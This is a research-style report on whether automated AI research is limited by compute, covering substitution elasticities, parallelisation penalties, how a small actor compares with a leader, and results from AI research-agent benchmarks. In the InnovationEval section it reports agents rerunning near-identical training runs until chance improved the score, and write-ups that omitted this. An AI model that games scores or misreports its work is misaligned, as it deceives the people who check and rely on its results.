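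The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The researchers had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

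When the input is research compute, the estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

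The two versions disagree because models grew so quickly. Each unit of computing got cheaper, and companies used much more of it per employee, as if they were substituting computing for staff. But the price of an experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so they apparently couldn't replace those experiments with staff.

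Neither estimate is strong. The first falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that the inputs are complements. The second estimate depends on the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect is being estimated. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

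Denain and Wu's later figures also imply that OpenAI's other R&D compute cost about nine times as much as its final training runs in 2024, far from a third. A different ratio wouldn't change the estimates of *σ* as long as the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has published one company's ratio over several years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

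### Davidson's case for a loose limit

Without good data on AI research, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a study of US manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4 and a cap of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15 but thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

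The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the true limit is looser. Davidson also notes that substitution is easier over longer periods, because companies find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would still have to learn which new ways of working are better, and that could require experiments too.

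The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Better researchers could loosen the limit for AI research as a whole, but a small holder of open weights would gain little, because all its copies have the same ability and the leading laboratories probably have a better model.

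Davidson's most persuasive argument is that abundant labour could get more out of a fixed number of chips. AI researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear and speed up all the software involved. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such improvements, so manufacturing may be a poor comparison. Some evidence for the argument comes from 2026. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol model autonomously made inference more efficient in several ways, which lets the same hardware do more work. For these reasons, Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful.

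Davidson also argues that researchers need only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by computing power. Better training data or better software around an existing model might be enough, even if large experiments remained scarce.

The note concludes that the difference between a *ρ* of −0.2 and 0 hardly matters until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference's importance, because in the table it is already threefold at 900 times today's labour, which is large in a race between laboratories. Davidson's overall forecast is a cautious 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

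#### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. The supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had enough other chips to run the copies.

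The researchers estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. In this report's equal-weight calculation, a factor of 2 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −1, and a factor of 20 to about −0.07, so their answers cover nearly the whole range in dispute. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already queuing for chips.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. Field and colleagues more recently interviewed more people, but asked about constraints in general rather than about a specific speed. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of their 25 interviews, and some of the researchers interviewed saw it as an engineering problem that further growth could solve.

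#### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. They spread this over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025:

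4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain is probably below 9%, though the authors think the gain has been rising. A shortage of experiments could push it down again, because better AI researchers add less and less when they cannot test their ideas.

The authors suggest that a company could learn how far labour can replace experiments by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more experiment compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

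### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Davidson argues that researchers can run more experiments without more chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

Whitfill and Wu point out that the better algorithms improve the largest training runs by the same proportion. The frontier moves up, and the number of experiments that fit near it doesn't change. They write that number as:

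*E* = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment using a thousandth of the computing power of a full-size run reliably predicts the full-size result, *x* is 1,000, and a company with enough research compute for one full-size run can carry out 1,000 useful experiments instead. A constant *x* doesn't affect whether runaway progress is possible. But if AI researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, *x* grows and computing power limits progress less.

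Davidson also argues that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which suggests that those experiments weren't essential.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that complicates this argument. In it, Gundlach and others estimated that algorithmic progress in pre-training was a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Steady progress may therefore have depended on models growing, because some improvements help only large models. By this report's calculation, these rates compound over three years to a factor of 16 at large scale and 3.4 at small scale. Small experiments may still be useful, since researchers might be able to predict from them which methods will do better in a large model.

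The researchers Forethought interviewed gave examples where that would have been difficult. One said that generative adversarial networks, an older method of producing images, could fail at small scale and work at a larger one. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's training. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone testing it only on the older models could have abandoned one of the most useful methods in the field.

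But small experiments are already standard practice, and the interviewees thought AI labour would help small experiments most. Their main cost is usually writing the code, whereas the main cost of a large experiment is computing. The need for large experiments probably depends on the kind of research. Researchers can tell almost immediately whether a faster way to run a model works, but the merits of a new model design may appear only after a long and expensive training run.

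### A thousand chips against a hundred thousand

Suppose a newcomer has 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips and a leader has 100,000. Both have the same open-weight model, and both use half their chips to run AI research agents and half to run experiments. If each H200 can run 1.4 agents, as measured with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newcomer can run about 700 agents and the leader about 70,000.

Suppose also that a full-size training run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, the middle of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. The table gives this report's calculation of how many experiments each actor could complete in a year.

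| Size of experiment, as a share of a full run | Newcomer, 500 chips | Leader, 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | one in 26 years | 4 |
| 1% | 4 | 390 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 3,900 |
| 0.01% | 390 | 39,000 |

The leader can run 100 times as many experiments in every row. Multiplying both inputs by 100 multiplies *Y* by 100 whatever the value of *ρ*, so the elasticity of substitution doesn't determine how far ahead the leader is. The parallelisation penalty would narrow the difference in speed, but by the same amount in every row.

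The rows differ in whether the newcomer can do useful research at all. If results from experiments at 0.01% of full size also hold in a large model, the newcomer can run more than one useful experiment a day. Its 700 agents could then spend their time choosing and improving the best ideas, and they might well find something that the leader had missed. Training a full-size model with that discovery would still take the newcomer 13 years on all 1,000 chips, so it would have to rent more chips, find a partner with a larger cluster or publish the idea for others to use.

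If experiments have to be at least 1% of full size, the newcomer can run only four a year, or one for every 180 agents, so more agents would hardly help. Running only 140 agents on 100 chips and using the other 900 chips for experiments would be better, but it would still allow only about seven experiments a year, and a couple of bad choices would waste months. The leader could make hundreds of bad choices and still learn a great deal.

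These figures apply to research on training models from scratch. Someone with open weights can also work on post-training, which improves a model that someone else trained at great expense. A group that downloads Kimi K3 can test a new fine-tuning method directly on a leading model instead of guessing from results on a small one. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's computing power and that talent limits it more than chips do. The same person expected abundant AI labour to find better prompts and software for running agents. Publishing the weights therefore makes the premise that research needs a large supply of chips for experiments look much weaker for this kind of work.

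A newcomer can also avoid some experiments by copying what has worked for others. Denain and Wu note that if most research spending goes on exploration, a follower who learns the results could match the leader for a fraction of the cost. The follower would then probably use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs than the leader does. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since the share of R&D compute it uses for final runs is close to OpenAI's.

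MiniMax's $141 million would pay for roughly 5,000 to 11,000 chips for a year at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. That is at least five times as many chips as the newcomer has, and MiniMax still spent more than three-quarters of the money on work other than final runs. Epoch AI doubts that learning from the leaders can make up for even a tenfold difference in computing power. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime.

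## Diminishing returns to running more copies

In the comparison of the two actors' chips, the leader ran 70,000 agents and the newcomer ran 700, so the formula gave the leader 100 times as much research labour. The leader's real advantage is smaller because the 70,000th agent adds less than the first. The size of this drop-off determines both how far ahead a large fleet gets and how much any fleet achieves.

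### Why extra copies add less

Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined long runs in which several agents worked on the same programming problem. In one run, two agents started from the same program, added the same feature and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. In another run, the agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued to a billion, repeatedly declaring their work optimal.

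Duplication is more wasteful in research than in most work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the inputs will at least double the output of ordinary goods, but a second team that finds the same algorithm adds almost nothing.

Some research steps also have to happen in order, so more copies can't do them all at once. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. AI researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next, and some computations within a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish.

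Agents that work together must spend effort coordinating. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B a shared forum and 12 hours to work on hard optimisation problems. A team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four problems where they tried large teams. This evidence is limited, with one to five runs for each team size, and in the largest teams the forum's index left out older posts that an agent had already read.

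The forum also spread the same approach through the team. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents that never communicate can't copy each other, but 50 of them still achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 did. Trammell considers the shared biases of today's copies a severe limitation, however clever each copy is. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train copies to differ, and that AI teams could then think in more varied ways than human teams.

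### The parallelisation penalty

Economists summarise these losses in the exponent λ, the parallelisation penalty, which they also call the "stepping on toes" effect. If one actor has *n* times as many copies as another, and everything else is equal, then:

ratio of useful research effort = *n*^λ

Doubling the number of copies doubles the work done if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0. The table gives this report's calculations for values in between.

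| λ | Effort with 100 times the copies | Effort with 10,000 times the copies | Increase in copies needed to double the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 times | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 4-fold |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 630 times | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 2-fold |

A low λ greatly narrows the lead of a large fleet. A fleet of a million copies is 10,000 times the size of a fleet of 100, but at a λ of 0.3 it does only 16 times as much useful research. That is still a big lead, since the larger fleet would do in about three weeks what takes the smaller one a year.

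A low λ also reduces what any fleet adds. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers adds 10,000 equally good copies, giving it 11 times as many researchers. Its research becomes about five times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only about doubles in speed if λ is 0.3. Arguing that small fleets can keep up because λ is low therefore also means accepting that automating research would speed it up much less than the number of copies suggests.

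### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant and above zero, an actor can make research as fast as it likes by adding enough copies. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a ceiling instead:

effective research input = the smaller of the researchers available and the researchers who can usefully work at once

The second quantity depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one such tool, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is another.

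Suppose today's tools can make use of at most 10,000 copies on a research programme. An actor with a million copies would then get no more research done than an actor with 10,000 until somebody improved the tools. The figure of 10,000 is illustrative, as Trammell doesn't estimate the limit.

In the past, Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers usually held research back more than the ceiling did. Automation could reverse this. AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and so on. What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

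- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, progress keeps accelerating, but less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past growth rates can therefore rule out runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, but they can't establish that it will happen. Even if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, a ceiling might stop that trend from continuing once there are millions of automated researchers.

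The ceiling may also differ between actors. Wang and colleagues published their code, so anyone with an open-weight model can organise agents in the same way. A leading laboratory could keep better tools to itself, giving it an advantage that others couldn't remove by downloading a model.

### When progress sustains itself on fixed chips

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute. The model separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

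Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with no increase in the supply of AI labour. Progress sustains itself only when both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = *g*(efficiency) ÷ *g*(research input) = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = *g*(capability) ÷ [(1 − *σ*) × *g*(research input)] ≈ 3.45

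Here *g* is a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale. For capability, it is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Tadepalli estimates this rate from METR's time horizons. The elasticity *σ*, set at 0.61, measures how easily one research task can replace another.

An efficiency return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. That margin is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible inputs, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli says the inputs are too poor to treat that share as a probability. Estimates of efficiency progress alone differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of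 experiments could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held.

Neither condition depends on how many chips an actor has. In the model, a newcomer with few chips can sustain its research whenever a leader with many can, but its research moves more slowly. When efficiency limits progress and AI does nearly all the work, research output becomes proportional to the number of chips, so a leader with 100 times the newcomer's chips moves through the same stages 100^λ times as fast. This report calculates from Tadepalli's equations that, if the newcomer could copy nothing from the leader, progress that took the leader one year would take the newcomer 4 years at a λ of 0.3 and 25 years at 0.7.

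### Estimates of λ

Tadepalli's data cannot separate λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel, from how quickly ideas get harder to find. They show how much progress came from a given growth in research, which depends on both. A field with a low λ and plentiful ideas can have the same history as one with a high λ and scarce ideas. Cunningham and colleagues can likewise estimate only the combined return. That is enough to judge whether progress sustains itself, but comparing two fleets requires a separate estimate of λ.

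Direct estimates come mostly from human research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier economic studies and found an average of about 0.2. The estimates varied widely and showed some publication bias. They tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the size of its workforce, the closest equivalent to counting copies.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that the exponent λ is 0.6 for AI research. λ falls to 0.3 (range 0.15 to 0.6) if an actor adds researchers but no experiment compute. Forethought presents the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

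Experiments with agents provide new evidence about λ. Zhang and colleagues found that using 15 agents instead of 1, with the same total number of tokens, cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. If the results were equally good, λ would be log(6.6) ÷ log(15), or about 0.7. The results were similar in at least one comparison, although the best number of agents varied between tasks.

| Basis | Exponent | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
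|---|---|---|
| Studies of human research (Sequeira and Neves) | about 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| Forethought, with no extra experiments | 0.3 (0.15 to 0.6) | 4 times (2 to 16) |
| Forethought, with experiments growing equally | 0.6 | 16 times |
| 1 to 15 agents (Zhang and colleagues) | about 0.7 | 25 to 29 times, if the trend continued |

The last two columns are partly this report's calculations. The final row extrapolates well beyond 15 agents, which is risky because λ may fall as the number of agents grows. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51% and 1,024 reached 55%. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that. These figures suggest that the benefit of adding agents shrinks, but they don't give a value for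 λ because a test score doesn't measure research progress. The formula fitted in *AIRA_2* (2026) has a similar shape, with gains that depend on the logarithm of the number of agents.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. It brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model.

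Chan and colleagues think AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which is an intuitive argument for a higher λ. Having a tenth as many researchers would halve the pace at a λ of 0.3 and cut it to a fifth at 0.7. Readers who find the larger slowdown more believable have a reason to prefer the higher value, though laboratories' own staff would be better placed to judge.

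Trammell proposes a more direct test, which is to give larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun and measure how much progress each group makes. Fixing the period separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### How copies differ from human teams

Estimates based on people may understate the returns to running more copies of an AI. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and can read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Hiring also tends to lower the average quality of a human team because the best candidates are scarce, whereas the thousandth copy is as good as the first. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran around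 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. It is unknown whether 1,000 would have been enough.

Better organisation can recover some of the losses. Wang and colleagues found that ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, because the teams could pursue different approaches. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles wrote chip programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those written by agents working independently.

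Directing agents centrally has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues put a manager agent in charge of each team, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Zhang and colleagues had more success with an adviser that read a summary of all the results and assigned a different experiment to each worker. The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so coordination need not take much computing power.

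Copies also differ from people in speed. In Forethought's model, running 30 times as many copies makes research 2.8 times as fast, while running copies that think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Speed helps more because a faster copy doesn't duplicate anyone else's work.

But faster copies need more chips each. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi K3, making each copy five times as fast meant that the same chips could run only one twenty-fifth as many. By this report's calculation with Forethought's exponents, the extra speed would multiply the pace of research by 2.2 and the loss of copies would divide it by 2.6, leaving research about 15% slower. Faster copies would produce a net gain only if λ were below 0.5, so the best balance between speed and number of copies depends on that uncertain exponent.

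### One rack for a year

An owner can also give each copy more time to think. Suppose someone has a single GB200 rack for a year. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it can run about 3,600 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second, which comes to 4 trillion output tokens. Suppose also that an ordinary attempt at a research idea takes 40 million tokens. The owner could make many such attempts or put more thinking into fewer of them, as in this report's calculation:

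| Tokens per attempt | Attempts in a year | Time for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 100,000 | 13 days |
| 400 million | 10,000 | 4 months |
| 4 billion | 1,000 | 3.6 years |

The last option doesn't fit into a year. To make it fit, the owner would have to run the copies faster, which lowers the rack's total output, or split each attempt among several copies, which brings back the coordination problems. A year has time for 27 rounds of ordinary attempts, so later ones can build on what earlier ones found. It has time for only two full rounds of four-month attempts.

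Wang and colleagues' statistical model helps to compare the first two options. It assumes that only the best result matters, that the owner can recognise it, and that the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution. The expected best of *N* attempts is then roughly:

average quality + standard deviation × √(2 ln *N*)

If scores are normally distributed, the best of n attempts scores roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, which is 4.8 for 100,000 attempts and 4.3 for 10,000. Making a tenth as many attempts therefore lowers the best score by only about half a standard deviation, and thinking ten times as long on each attempt is worthwhile if it raises the average score by more than that. It may not, since doubling an agent's working time in one of Wang and colleagues' tests raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

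In routine work, where every success is useful, ordinary copies are better unless extra thinking makes success much more likely. The case for extra thinking is stronger when ideas need testing, because testing 100,000 proposals takes far more compute than an owner with one rack is likely to have.

By the same formula, a leader with 100 racks could make 10 million ordinary attempts, but its best result would be only 0.9 standard deviations above the small owner's. This probably understates the leader's advantage. If a few research ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest, the value of ideas doesn't follow a normal distribution, and a leader that can make and test 100 times as many attempts is much more likely to find one of those few.

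## What research agents have achieved on limited budgets

Most of the evidence on AI research agents comes from tests that give one or a few agents a fixed budget for experiments and compare their results with what people achieved. Many holders of open weights could afford these budgets, so the tests give some idea of what each copy in a small fleet could contribute. Nobody seems to have tested how much faster a fleet of 10,000 copies makes progress than a fleet of 100 on the same AI research problem.

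Early agents were fast but gained little from extra time. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven AI research tasks, each with one to six H100s. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. When both had 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

### Choosing the next experiment

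Newer models use a long budget much better than older ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental taste", the ability to design good experiments and learn from the results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as fine-tuning and choosing training data. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The first model then decides what to try next. Its thinking has no limit except a 120-hour deadline, but its experiments can use only 40 hours of chip time.

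At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach it

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. A second measure compares final scores regardless of time, with 0 for a naive solution and 1 for the expert's. The table shows some results.

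| Model | Weights | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | – | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.49) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.71) | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.78 |
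| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.19) | 0.23 |

The two best open-weight models ended up close to the expert, but slowly. Going by the multipliers, GLM-5.3 would need about four times as much chip time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, and Kimi K3 about five times as much. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0). At that rate, by this report's calculation, the two models were six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, in line with the earlier working figure for the capability lag. The intervals are wide, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

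An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Chip time made up at most $100 of the $282, leaving about $180 for tokens. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, so by this report's calculation the tokens cost about $22 per researcher-day, far below the $300 suggested by OpenAI's spending on agents.

Part of the reason is that the tasks suit agents. Each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is consistent with agents depending on quick feedback.

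### More thinking in place of more experiments

An owner who is short of chips for experiments could let the model think longer about each experiment. With Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that had to write 200,000 tokens during an experiment before it could sit idle. This version searched the literature more widely, predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

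This version used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, but cost 53% more in total. The interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

Even if the gain is real, it may not be worth the money on experiments this small. The extra thinking would save about 11 of the 40 hours on one H100, worth $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. It costs roughly $140, by this report's calculation from their relative costs, so it would pay for itself only if each experiment occupied at least five chips. The time saved could still matter, because buying a second H100 wouldn't recover those 11 hours if each experiment depends on the last.

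Better taste could also affect whether AI progress sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 9% more productive, when at least 15% would be necessary. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect. On their tasks, the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, which is like having about 15% more experiment compute per point:

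ln(2) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.15

In a fully automated laboratory, the two effects together would be enough for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the two effects would be enough only for the upper half of those values, and for none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as quickly in research on the largest models as in tasks on one H100, which nobody has shown.

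### Finding new methods

Agents have been much better at improving a score than at inventing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that agents submitted in TasteVal. Most followed a known recipe or combined published techniques, some changed a technique, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either: 72% of their solutions combined published techniques and only 8% changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not call for it.

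Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention directly, with a much larger budget. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their techniques were judged against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

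Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing.

GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when it had the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

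InnovationEval has covered only one human discovery so far, and no open-weight models, so the 15% is weak evidence of how agents would do on other problems. But small actors could afford the budget of 3,000 GPU-hours, which costs $7,500 at $2.50 an hour. The newcomer in the earlier example, with 500 chips for experiments, could run an attempt of that size every six hours. More attempts might eventually succeed, but someone would have to check every result, and the models' misleading write-ups make checking laborious.

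Other tests also suggest that the agents' judgement limits them more than their computing budget does. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes an experiment by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University. The team took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to a system built on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments and wrote reasonable literature reviews, but the papers' authors scored its work 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on its hypotheses too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused.

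*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise found that computing was not the bottleneck for its agents. In November, five models all missed the target on FrontierML, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). This benchmark is a set of 25 research challenges in which agents get 12 hours with H100s and must design their own experiments and measures of success. Results were also discouraging on MLS-Bench, whose 140 tasks require a better method rather than a higher score, according to 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026).

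Running many copies of a model wouldn't prevent these failures, since every copy would have the same poor judgement. For research that needs a new idea, the quality of the model currently seems to matter more than the number of copies, though that could change within a few model generations.

### Results with more computing power

The strongest evidence that agents speed up AI research comes from companies with far more chips than a small holder has. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

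Agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. The lower rate is a problem for groups with few chips, which need good inference software to get the most out of them and may not have engineers to write it.

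OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the increase could come from people learning what agents are good at. In a survey of these researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents can't yet replace most of a team's experiments.

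Ideas still came mostly from people, with one notable exception. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights about pre-training. No agent in the low-budget tests achieved as much, but Codex worked with experts and had a great deal of computing power. By October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices.

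METR's public tests also show rapid progress on work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete half of the tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and they usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Newsroom America reported that the models did worse on tasks that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

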